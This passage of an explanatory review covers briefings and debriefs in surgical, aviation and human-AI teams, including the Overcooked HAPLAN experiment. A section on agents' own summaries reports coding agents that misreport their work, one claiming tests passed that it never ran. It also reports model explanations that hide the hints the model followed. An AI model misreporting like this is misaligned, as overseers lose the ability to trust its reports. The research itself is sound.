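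The pairs in the briefing group first watched a seven-minute video about a format called TEAM. The letters stand for time-in items (safety points from the earlier checklist), emergency help and equipment, the plan for the patient's airway, and medication. The briefings averaged about two and a half minutes. Eleven pairs interrupted theirs to do something they had just discussed, such as preparing a drug.

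The patient was a 22-year-old man with appendicitis. Once he was asleep, the pairs could not get a breathing tube into his windpipe or give him oxygen any other way. The only option left was a cricothyroidotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck into the windpipe. The researchers wanted to know whether a briefing would help the pairs decide on it sooner.

Pairs who had held a briefing were no faster to make the cut. They took 8 minutes 31 seconds on average, compared with 8 minutes 16 seconds for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. None of the briefings had mentioned the procedure, which is needed in only about one in 50,000 anaesthetics, and people lose the skill within months without practice. In both groups, more experienced anaesthetists reached the decision sooner.

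The briefing did seem to affect the earlier steps. When the breathing tube failed, most pairs in the briefing group switched to a device that sits above the vocal cords, while the others mostly went back to a face mask. The briefing group also moved on from their first alternative sooner. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that a briefing helps with the steps it explicitly covers. However, only eight of the 19 pairs in the briefing group had discussed a first alternative, compared with three of the 17 others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also treat these secondary results as exploratory.

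Talking about a step did not always change what people did. Thirteen pairs in the briefing group mentioned the number to call for help, compared with six in the other group, but the briefing group called no sooner. The researchers suggest that staff in some departments call for help only when they have run out of options, and that a briefing might delay the call by making them feel more in control.

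The trial tests whether briefings improve the work. It did not measure whether they brought the two partners' expectations closer together, so it does not test whether shared expectations are the reason for any improvement.

### The surgical safety checklist

The best-known briefing in surgery is part of the surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization recommended in 2008. Just before the first incision, the team holds a "time-out" to introduce themselves, confirm the patient, procedure and site, and mention any critical events they anticipate. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. But when Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals in Ontario, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent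 and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. The way teams use the checklist may explain some of the difference. *No signs of check-list fatigue* (Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies finding that teams often skip items, rush or pay little attention, and that surgeons in particular have been reluctant to adopt the procedure. Ticking boxes without listening, like the briefings that airline crews recited by rote, may also give a team a false sense of security.

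### Briefings during the operation

A time-out cannot cover what the surgeon finds after the operation begins. The surgeon may change the plan, and colleagues who cannot see into the patient may not realise it. In one observational study, surgeons addressed less than 1 percent of their communication to the whole team.

The StOP? protocol is a briefing for this stage. The surgeon pauses at a natural break, calls the team to the table, and explains the current status (St), the next objectives (O) and any likely problems (P). The question mark stands for an invitation to ask questions or raise concerns. The briefing usually takes 30 to 90 seconds.

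Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, studied 371 planned operations at three Swiss hospitals, 165 before the hospitals introduced the protocol and 206 afterwards. At or near the end of each operation, staff rated on a seven-point scale how well informed they had felt about what the surgeons were doing and planning. They also rated how easily they could have asked a question or raised an issue. The averages below are adjusted for hospital, whether the surgery was open or keyhole, and difficulty.

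| Role | Felt informed: before | After | Ease of speaking up: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (junior surgeons) | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.07 | 6.06 |
| Scrub technicians | 5.96 | 6.10 | 5.91 | 6.28 |
| Anaesthesia staff | 4.83 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 6.09 |
| Circulators | 5.24 | 5.80 | 5.81 | 6.09 |

With briefings, anaesthesia staff and the circulators who bring supplies to the table felt significantly better informed. Both groups work away from the incision and had started with the lowest scores. Residents and scrub technicians, who stand at the table where they can see and hear the surgeon, already felt well informed. Everyone except the residents found it significantly easier to speak up. A briefing helps most when people lack other ways to get the information, as a partner who has just arrived usually would.

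However, staff could feel informed without knowing the plan. The researchers did not check whether staff would name the same next step as the surgeon, which a card-sorting test might have shown. Staff also knew about the new protocol, which could have influenced their ratings. Because the study compared two periods, other changes in the hospitals might have contributed to the results, although the hospitals started the protocol at different times and the mix of operations was similar.

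The protocol was no more effective in difficult operations, even though most groups felt less informed during them. Surgeons under pressure may explain less at the times their colleagues need more information. Teams held the briefing in 96 percent of operations in the second period, but a researcher was in the room, so they would probably hold it less often in everyday practice.

A larger study of the same project, published in 2022, reported fewer deaths, unplanned repeat operations and prolonged hospital stays after the protocol was introduced. This is the most encouraging result for briefings in surgery, but this study too only compared the periods before and after the change. The 2026 study did not link staff ratings to patients' outcomes, so it is still unclear whether better-informed teams explain the improvement.

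The protocol also seems to have improved the time-out. Timm-Holzer and colleagues had wondered whether adding another briefing would cause "checklist fatigue" and make staff take the time-out less seriously. Observers assessed 154 time-outs before the change and 202 after it. The later ones were more complete, calmer and quieter, and staff were more engaged. The observers did not know the research question, but surgeons announced any planned StOP? briefing at the end of the time-out, so the observers could probably tell which period they were in.

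### Written agreements among student teams

Mathieu and Rapp (2009), in *Laying the Foundation for Successful Team Performance Trajectories*, studied team charters, which are written agreements about how a team will work together, among 32 teams of MBA students competing in a business simulation. They assessed the quality of each team's charter and strategy. Teams with better strategies performed better, and those with both a good strategy and a good charter sustained the best results.

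This suggests that an agreement about working together is most useful alongside a sound plan for the task itself. But the study compared better charters with worse ones, and a capable, conscientious team might both write a good charter and run its simulated company well. The students worked together over many decisions, so a charter had more time to help than a briefing for one operation would.

### People and AI partners

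In their review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues say that human-AI teams often underperform because of poor team cognition and a lack of mutual understanding. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* adds that people tend to fall back on brief, shallow exchanges with AI agents instead of coordinating as they would with other people.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants from 2007 to 2024. Most concentrated on dividing up roles, coordinating work and developing shared mental models, and few looked at how human-agent teams form.

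The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommended testing whether training methods for human teams also work with AI teammates. It also advised concentrating on the task for the time being, because AI systems did not understand basic ideas about teamwork. Current language models can at least discuss a plan and who should do what, so the advice to concentrate on the task is partly out of date.

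Since then, researchers have tried guiding people through their first attempts at using an AI partner. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which guided participants worked with the AI much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, but did no better on a design task. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same teamwork advantage on a logistics task, where guided teams also tended to score higher. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examines more generally whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills they need with an AI partner.

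*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a briefing. Sixty people played a game in which they and an AI each flew an aircraft. They had to work out which targets were hostile and then identify those targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of them. The AI followed fixed rules, and its aircraft was harder to damage. All participants learned the rules and the commands they could give. Twenty then read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and its strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 had a practice round with the AI, and the remaining 20 had neither.

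Over four rounds, the document group averaged 1,287 points, the practice group 1,295 and the control group 1,275, which is practically the same. On a three-question quiz about what the AI would do, they averaged 1.85, 1.84 and 1.50 respectively, and again the differences were not significant. If every question had two possible answers, as in the published example, guessing would average 1.5, the same as the control group's score.

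The preparation did change how people played. Both prepared groups were more likely to send the sturdier AI aircraft to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The control group then began to work this out too, so the preparation saved the other groups a little time. But the document may have made people too cautious. Many of its readers left all the dangerous work to the AI, a strategy that typically earned about 1,300 points but ruled out finishing early for a large bonus. Eight readers also said they had needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

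People who had practised with the AI were more willing to let it set its own priorities. Several people in the other two groups avoided that setting because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the score counted. However, the practice group reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to explore.

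In this experiment, people learned what to expect from the AI, but the AI followed fixed rules, so it had no expectations about them and could adapt to their plans only by following their commands. A briefing, as pilots and surgeons use the word, would need a partner that can also take in what the person intends to do.

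## Debriefs after the task, for human teams and for AI partners

A debrief is a structured review after a task, in which partners compare what they expected with what happened so that the same people or agents do better next time. It may reveal a difference that neither partner would have thought to mention in a briefing, when they could only share expectations. The US Army has held debriefs, which it calls "after-action reviews", for decades, and they are increasingly common in aviation and medicine.

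### Finding the mismatch

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), who pooled the research on debriefs, count a review as a debrief only if it has four elements. Participants must work out lessons for themselves instead of just hearing them from a coach. The aim must be to improve, not to grade anyone. The discussion must deal with specific events rather than general strengths and weaknesses. It must also draw on more than one source of information, such as several people's memories, or one person's memory and a video. These criteria exclude performance appraisals and private diaries.

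Foushee describes a crew whose flight engineer asked the captain about an alarm, got no answer and disabled it. In a debrief after landing, the engineer might explain that silence seemed like permission, and the captain that it wasn't meant that way. Both would have acted sensibly on different understandings of silence. They could then agree that nobody disables an alarm without a spoken yes, and that whoever disables one says so aloud. They could have agreed on this in a briefing, but they had no reason to think of it then.

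### How much debriefs help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals. The debriefs lasted about 18 minutes on average. The pooled effect was d = 0.67, meaning that average scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with a debrief than without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief does as well as a team at the 75th percentile of those without one.

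The paper describes this as a 25 percent improvement. All its percentages match rises in percentile, here from the 50th to the 75th, so the figure doesn't mean that scores rose by a quarter. Without three samples that had extremely large effects, d falls to 0.54, which corresponds to about the 71st percentile.

Keiser and Arthur's later *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect, a d of 0.79. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the second only partly confirms the first. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only performance, such as game scores, hospital records and expert ratings, while Keiser and Arthur used several training outcomes, a category that usually includes what people learned and what they thought of the training.

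Most of this evidence comes from training rather than work. In the 2013 analysis, 40 of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks. The six from real settings had a d of 0.56, which is the best estimate here of what a debrief does for people at work. Gains were much larger on subjective ratings (1.07) than on objective measures (0.58). Many studies did not assign people at random, so some teams that held debriefs might have done better without them.

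Both analyses found that debriefs work better when the participants, the subject and the measure of success match. In the 2013 analysis, debriefs in which teams discussed their teamwork had a d of 1.20 for team performance and 0.41 for individual performance. However, the 1.20 includes two of the three extreme samples, and without them it drops to 0.55.

The analyses disagree about facilitators and recordings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a d of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples had no facilitator. They also found that videos and similar aids made almost no difference. Keiser and Arthur found that objective recordings consistently helped, and that reviews worked best when participants led them, either as a team or with such a recording. In their analysis, a tightly structured format helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. Keiser and Arthur's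 findings would suit people working with AI agents, because they will rarely have a facilitator but can usually get a log.

### A record to review together

For a debrief, an AI partner would need a record of what it did, a truthful account of why, and a way to apply the lesson to the next task. The record is the easiest to provide, because software can log the AI's actions.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes the After-Action Explanation tool, which a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built around such a log. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay two synchronised videos, one from each player's viewpoint, with marks on the timeline where the agent made a decision. GPT-4 answers questions in a chat window beside the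 videos.

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the agent, a log of events and the time at which the person paused the replay, but not the videos. One of the two agents follows a decision tree, a set of fixed rules that depend on how much of the house is finished and what the person is doing. The log records which rule was active, so if the person notices that this agent kept chopping wood when they already had enough, GPT-4 can look up why. The person can then plan around that rule in the next game.

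It is unknown whether the tool improves teamwork. Gu and colleagues only outlined an experiment, in which people would build three houses with or without a review after each, and they don't appear to have reported results. The person learns about the agent from the review, but the agent plays the next game by the same rules. Gu and colleagues suggest using the review conversation to change the agent's behaviour, but leave that for future work.

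*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports experimental results for a different tool. In the experiment, 66 people each supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles on a search mission. They took over the driving when a vehicle needed help, and corrected it when it marked the wrong object as a target. The simulation paused five times for questions about what each vehicle was doing and what it would do next, which tested the participants' situation awareness.

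Everyone then reviewed four moments from the mission and completed a second mission on a new map. One group used the virtual spectator interface, a replay that coloured the road by hazard level, outlined each vehicle according to whether it was driving itself, and displayed the participant's own steering and button presses. Another group watched a plain screen recording, and the third group only heard a spoken description. The table gives the average improvement from the first mission to the second.

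| Review format | Task performance | Situation awareness | Awareness, people who began below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual spectator interface | 24% | 19% | 72% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Spoken description only | 20% | 20% | 42% |

None of the differences between the formats was statistically significant. Dallas and colleagues highlight the last column, but it covers only 28 people, and a gain of a few points looks large as a percentage of a low starting score. Every group had a review, so practice alone might explain the improvement. Under Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition, these reviews were not quite debriefs, because the experimenter told participants what they should have done. The vehicles provided footage but did not generate their own account of what happened.

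### Is the agent's own summary reliable?

Reading a log takes time, so people who hand work to an AI agent often rely on its closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, the reports referred to about 9 percent of the actions. Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

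The agents dropped about 28 percent of the steps they had planned. The further they strayed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. This would be a serious fault in a debrief, which is meant to find where the work departed from expectations. However, part of the pattern comes from how the researchers built their index. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only when the agent has strayed, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan.

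A direct check of the claims is easier to interpret. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it had to work with and reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

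Yang and colleagues then built a checker in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the log, using a list of common errors. The checker caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. Given the same log but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60 percent. In a debrief, people can therefore establish much of what an agent did without trusting its summary, provided that someone has kept the log and knows which errors to look for.

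### Can a model explain why it acted?

When an agent follows a decision tree, the log can include the reason for each action. A language model has no such tree, so a debrief has to rely partly on the model's own explanation. That explanation should help a partner predict what the model will do next time, but it doesn't have to describe everything that happened inside the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then had to predict how it would answer a similar question in which one or two details were different. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

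(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 30 percent.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11 and 37 percent. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

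But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it did so on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A partner who had written that principle down after a debrief would have expected it to let the car drive straight on again. The test covered single answers by models from around the end of 2025, so it may not reflect how well current agents explain a long task done with a partner.

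Explanations can also leave out what mattered. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave test questions with misleading hints to 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 10,506 cases, a model followed the hint instead of giving the correct answer. More than half of the visible answers in these cases did not acknowledge the hint. The written reasoning often did, but in 11.8 percent of cases neither mentioned it. Having the reasoning as well as the answer therefore helps at a debrief. Exact rates like these call for some caution because they depend on who or what does the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic scoring methods to the same responses. One rated 69.7 percent of them faithful, and the other 82.6 percent.

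Researchers disagree about whether these explanations involve any introspection. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they probably don't, because language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own explanations, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Training may also help. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves gave explanations that tracked changes in their behaviour, even though the training examples stayed the same.

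An agent's admission of fault is weak evidence that it will behave differently. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually deal with their own mistakes, and they chose open admission in 96 percent of responses. In actual tasks, they openly admitted mistakes 23 percent of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) told six models that they had misjudged a writer's age and asked them to explain the error. DeepSeek V4 opened by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions and often accused itself of stereotyping. It was also the least accurate of the six and the most confident. None of the models could have improved between sessions, because they had no memory of earlier ones.

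### Carrying the lesson into the next task

The engineer and the captain would remember their rule about alarms. A language-model agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one, unless someone has stored the lesson where the agent will read it. Software projects, for example, keep instruction files for coding agents.

Storing lessons from past runs can improve an AI agent's performance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that draws one to three short lessons from each of an agent's runs and merges them into guidelines. On a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a set of 191 guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate by 9.5 percentage points. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and a strong model kept improving as the researchers added more.

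It is harder to learn from failure alone, which is where many debriefs begin. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested agents that kept lessons only from failed tasks, and only if people had checked the lessons and found them correct. The lessons helped a little when the agents repeated the tasks they had failed. On new tasks, the agents did no better than agents without lessons in four of five set-ups, because the lessons were too closely tied to the original task. In the cockpit example, such a lesson would be "don't switch off that alarm", when the useful lesson is that silence doesn't mean consent. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, also found that most of the benefit comes from the form in which an agent stores its experience.

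A good lesson can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they completed only 3 to 10 percent of the time without information from an earlier task. When the earlier task was still in the conversation and its details were still valid, they succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. When the details had changed, success fell to 46 percent after one earlier task and 26 percent after ten. Outdated experience was still better than none, but agents did worse the more often they had seen the old way work. An agent with a long history with one partner might have the same trouble when that partner changes a habit or someone else takes over. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends storing the record of a failed run with the lesson, so that the agent can check the lesson's basis before reusing it.

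### The first meeting and the second

A debrief can improve the second meeting between two partners, but it comes too late for the first. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that "light on means cat", but one animal in five is a rabbit. Alice leaves the light off for a rabbit, Bob guesses dog, and they lose 10 points. On average they score 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After the first rabbit they debrief and decide that Alice will take down the wall for any animal other than a cat or a dog. Their average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 from the next game on, but if they never meet again, the debrief does nothing for them as a pair.

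Partners who alternate between talking and playing over several rounds can use each debrief as the briefing for the next round. Airline crews may separate after a day or two, so the value of a debrief depends on what each pilot takes to the next crew. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli listed this carryover as an open question and noted that researchers had not adequately compared newly formed teams with established ones.

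Alice could take only part of her lesson to a new partner. Removing the wall for a rabbit would still work, but she and the new partner would have to agree on what the light means.

*Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, 2026) shows how a lesson from an earlier team can help people working with a simulated rescue robot for the first time. In the studies it builds on, people worked with the robot to dig out a buried victim and wrote down the patterns of teamwork they noticed. The researchers loaded one of the 209 recorded patterns into the robot before it worked with 20 new people for eight rounds each. The new teams saved the victim in 41.3 percent of rounds, compared with 25.7 percent in an earlier study without the stored pattern. In the first round, their success rate was 55 percent, compared with zero in the earlier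 study.

However, the pattern covered only the robot's actions, which were to pick up large rocks from the top of the pile and drop them at the side. Like taking down the wall, this was useful with any partner, so the experiment doesn't show that a convention between two partners can pass to a third. Kim and colleagues also compared two separate studies instead of assigning people at random. The last rounds added a brown rock that the pattern did not cover and that could make the rescue impossible if the team mishandled it. In the final two rounds, the teams with the stored pattern succeeded 5 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 24 and 25 percent for the earlier teams, and the victim suffered more harm from falling rocks.

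## A kitchen game in which a person and an AI agree a plan before each round

In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-Based Convention*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people agree a plan with an AI, play a cooking game with it, and revise the plan before the next round. They compared this AI, called HAPLAN, with agents that had prepared for unfamiliar partners only through training. The experiment was an early direct test of whether an agreement can replace zero-shot coordination.

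The game is Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues released for research in 2019 as a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a small grid with counters, pots and supplies. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. Unlike Alice and Bob in Cat and Dog, both cooks can see everything that matters, so they rarely need signals. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used the game to study zero-shot coordination.

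### Training with varied partners

Separately trained agents can develop different arbitrary habits in the kitchen game. In a layout called Coordination Ring, Zhang and Liang's team found that some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks take it. Two people could agree on one by saying "Let's go clockwise", but most researchers have instead tried to train agents that can work with either kind of partner, by having them practise with a varied population.

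In Fictitious Co-Play, the best-known method, developers first train a pool of self-play agents from different random starting points. They save copies from early, middle and late in training so that the pool includes both clumsy and skilled partners. They then freeze the pool and train a new agent to score as well as possible with its members.

Maximum-entropy population-based training keeps both stages but adds a bonus for variety in the pool, measured by how unpredictable the population's actions are as a whole. Hidden-utility self-play is based on the idea that people have preferences the score doesn't capture, such as enjoying deliveries more than fetching onions. Developers train some partners to act on such preferences, add them to the pool and train an agent that adapts to them.

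An agent that trains with many partners can also learn not to rely on any of them. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) built a kitchen game in which cooks earn more per dish if they pass ingredients to each other. Two scripted cooks who worked separately scored 306, while two who shared ingredients scored 408. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored about the same as the separate cooks, and people who played with them could not do much better. The researchers suspect this is because about a third of the partners in the training pool act at random and the agent has to make up for them.

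Working separately is a safe fallback, like taking down the wall in Cat and Dog, and here it earns three-quarters of the best score. If a failed attempt at sharing earned nothing, sharing would have to work more than 75 percent of the time to be worth trying. An attempt did earn nothing in Coordination Ring, when a person tried passing onions across the middle counter to one of Carroll's agents, which had never learned to work that way. The agent stood still for about 80 percent of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person switched to carrying ingredients round the ring as the agent did, the team scored 40.

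### Training in varied kitchens

Most of these methods train an agent in the same kitchen where researchers later test it. This is easier than real use, where a household robot would meet a new kitchen and a new person at once. Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to the kitchens. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 generated layouts for training, and its agent beat the alternatives when paired with a human proxy in five layouts it had never seen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a single agent by self-play, without varied partners, and found that practice in many different kitchens was enough to make it better at working with people. When they also added varied partners, their standard models did badly.

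Zhang and Liang's team got the combination to work by giving the agent a second task, predicting what the kitchen would look like a moment later. This depends partly on the partner's next move, so the agent has to learn something about the partner to predict well. Its behaviour changed with the partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when the partner was well trained, relying on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to put the last onion in a different pot so that at least one soup would get made.

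The team then recruited 73 people online, who played a short game with each of six agents in random order, without talking. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included agents from Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training. It had never seen the two kitchens used in the games, while most of the other agents had trained in them. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. However, it mostly learned its partners' general level of skill, not what a particular person was about to do.

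Language models can also play without a conversation. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models simulate several possible futures before each move. Their agent outperformed various other agents when paired with unfamiliar partners, and improved further with more computing time.

Success in this game may not show an ability to coordinate. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to agents' training the kinds of situation they might meet with an unknown partner. The agents then had much less trouble with new partners, which suggests that they had mostly failed because the situations were unfamiliar, not because they held a different convention. The agent that froze when an onion appeared on the counter may be an example. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable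 for testing zero-shot coordination. If they are right, an agreed plan could raise the score simply by keeping the pair in situations that the AI can handle.

### How HAPLAN makes a plan

HAPLAN does not train with a population of partners. Before each round, the person describes in ordinary language what they want to cook and who should do what. For example, they might ask the AI to help make onion soup, but only to put onions in the pot and not to take them from the lower supply.

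ChatGPT then turns the request into a plan in five separate sessions. Each starts with only one small question and the answers it needs from earlier sessions.

1. The first session extracts the dish and the AI's jobs from the request.
2. The second works out which pots the person means and splits the work. Any job that the AI doesn't have goes to the person.
3. The third fills in the details. If one onion supply is two steps from the pot and another is three steps away, it picks the nearer one, unless the person has ruled it out.
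4. The fourth estimates how long each job will take.
5. The fifth puts the jobs in order.

The plan is a pair of lists. In a kitchen called Many Orders, one plan had the person make onion soup in one pot while the AI made tomato soup in the next, and it gave coordinates for every onion, tomato and dish. The person reads the lists and can object, for example, because the AI would be fetching onions from a distant corner. The objection goes back to the first session, and the model plans again.

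The AI needs only two skills to carry out its list: fetching something from a place and delivering it to a place. It learned each by imitating about 50 recordings of people playing beside a partner. The partner moved at random so that the skills would still work wherever the other cook was.

Splitting the problem across separate sessions made the plans much more accurate with the model that Guan and colleagues used. They tried ten kinds of request and checked whether the final plan met each one. A single session got 48 percent of the plans right on average, compared with 83 percent for a four-part version of HAPLAN and 92 percent for the five-part version used in the main experiments. The single session got every plan wrong for four of the ten kinds, all of which limited the AI to one type of job at only some of the pots, such as filling the first pot and delivering nothing. Requests to fill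 every pot, or to fill and empty the same pot, usually went well. So the model failed most often when the person wanted a real division of labour. Language models have improved a lot since 2023 and may no longer need the problem split up, but someone still has to check that a fluent plan matches the request.

### The scores

Guan and colleagues first paired each agent with scripted partners that had strong preferences, such as one that only put tomatoes in pots. HAPLAN had the highest average score in nine of ten pairings. With the tomato-placing partner in the Distant Tomato kitchen, it scored 210, against 149 for hidden-utility self-play. A scripted partner never changes its habits, so an agent that starts with the right division of labour has a large advantage.

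The differences between agents were smaller with human partners, who can adjust. Twelve volunteers with little experience of the game played three rounds with each agent they tested in a given kitchen. They could talk with HAPLAN before every round, but not with the other agents. Each cell below gives the average scores in the first, second and third rounds.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy training | Hidden-utility self-play | HAPLAN |
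|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circle | 120, 138, 136 | 140, 154, 158 | 140, 154, 160 | 138, 160, 168 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 336, 350, 350 | 346, 350, 368 | 350, 362, 368 | 338, 360, 384 |
| Soup Coordination | 192, 194, 198 | 184, 186, 196 | 184, 196, 198 | 192, 204, 214 |
| Distant Tomato | 314, 338, 336 | 310, 332, 340 | 330, 348, 352 | 324, 356, 370 |
| Many Orders | 329, 340, 349 | 318, 342, 350 | 340, 372, 376 | 349, 382, 414 |
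| Average of the five | 258, 272, 274 | 260, 273, 282 | 269, 286, 291 | 268, 292, 310 |

In the first round, HAPLAN led outright only in Many Orders and tied for the lead in Soup Coordination. Its overall average was about the same as hidden-utility self-play's. By the second round it led in four of the five kitchens. The paper claims all five, but in Asymmetric Advantages HAPLAN scored 360 against 362. In the third round it led in every kitchen.

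According to the abstract, the average improvement over the state of the art is 15 percent. In the third round, the average lead across the kitchens is close to that only against Fictitious Co-Play, the weakest of the three rivals, at 14 percent. The lead is 9 percent over maximum-entropy training and between 6 and 7 percent over hidden-utility self-play, the strongest rival. That last lead is 19 points, or about one extra soup per round.

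For two partners who will meet only once, only the first round matters. In that round, HAPLAN used two simple skills and a plan agreed in conversation beforehand, and it matched the best training method, in which an agent learned from a whole population of partners. The agreement therefore replaced the training in the limited sense that it did equally well in the first round.

### Talk, practice and revision

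The sample is small and the paper reports no significance tests. If the spreads printed beside the averages are standard deviations between players, the third-round lead over hidden-utility self-play is clearly larger than chance would explain only in Soup Coordination. The lead appears in all five kitchens, but the same volunteers may have played in all of them, so the five results may not be independent. It is also unclear how many players each average covers. If every soup is worth 20 points, an average of 138 is possible with ten scores but not with twelve.

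Average scores also rose with practice. Between the first and third rounds, they rose by 42 points with HAPLAN and by 16 to 23 points with the agents that couldn't talk. About half of HAPLAN's gain might therefore have come without any conversation.

The other half has several possible causes. People who talked with HAPLAN had to think about the kitchen before they started, which might have improved their own play whatever the AI did. HAPLAN also follows a written list, so its behaviour is easier to predict than that of an agent trained by trial and error. And because people could talk before every round, they could use what had gone wrong in one round to plan the next. The studies of human teams found that debriefs generally improve performance, so the second and third conversations probably helped more than the first.

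One volunteer's experience in Asymmetric Advantages, where Guan and colleagues ran five rounds, shows how these causes can combine. The cooks have separate kitchens, one close to the serving point and the other close to the onions. The volunteer first proposed that each cook run one pot. After a round it was clear that the volunteer could deliver faster than the AI and the AI could fill pots faster, so they agreed that the AI would bring the onions and the volunteer would deliver the soup. This left the volunteer standing with a dish while the soup cooked. In the next round the volunteer gave the AI the same instructions but added a few onions before fetching the dish, and that worked well.

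Revising the agreement produced the first improvement. The second required no new agreement, but the partner had to keep behaving the same way while the volunteer tried something else. Adaptation in Cat and Dog also depends on the partner's behaviour staying the same.

A fairer comparison would include a version of HAPLAN that followed a sensible default plan, which people could read but not change. Another group could discuss the plan with HAPLAN once and then play all three rounds. Comparing the groups would show how much of the gain depends on discussing the plan and how much on revising it. A fairer comparison would also count the time people spent on the conversation, because the published scores cover only the cooking.

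### A plan or a convention?

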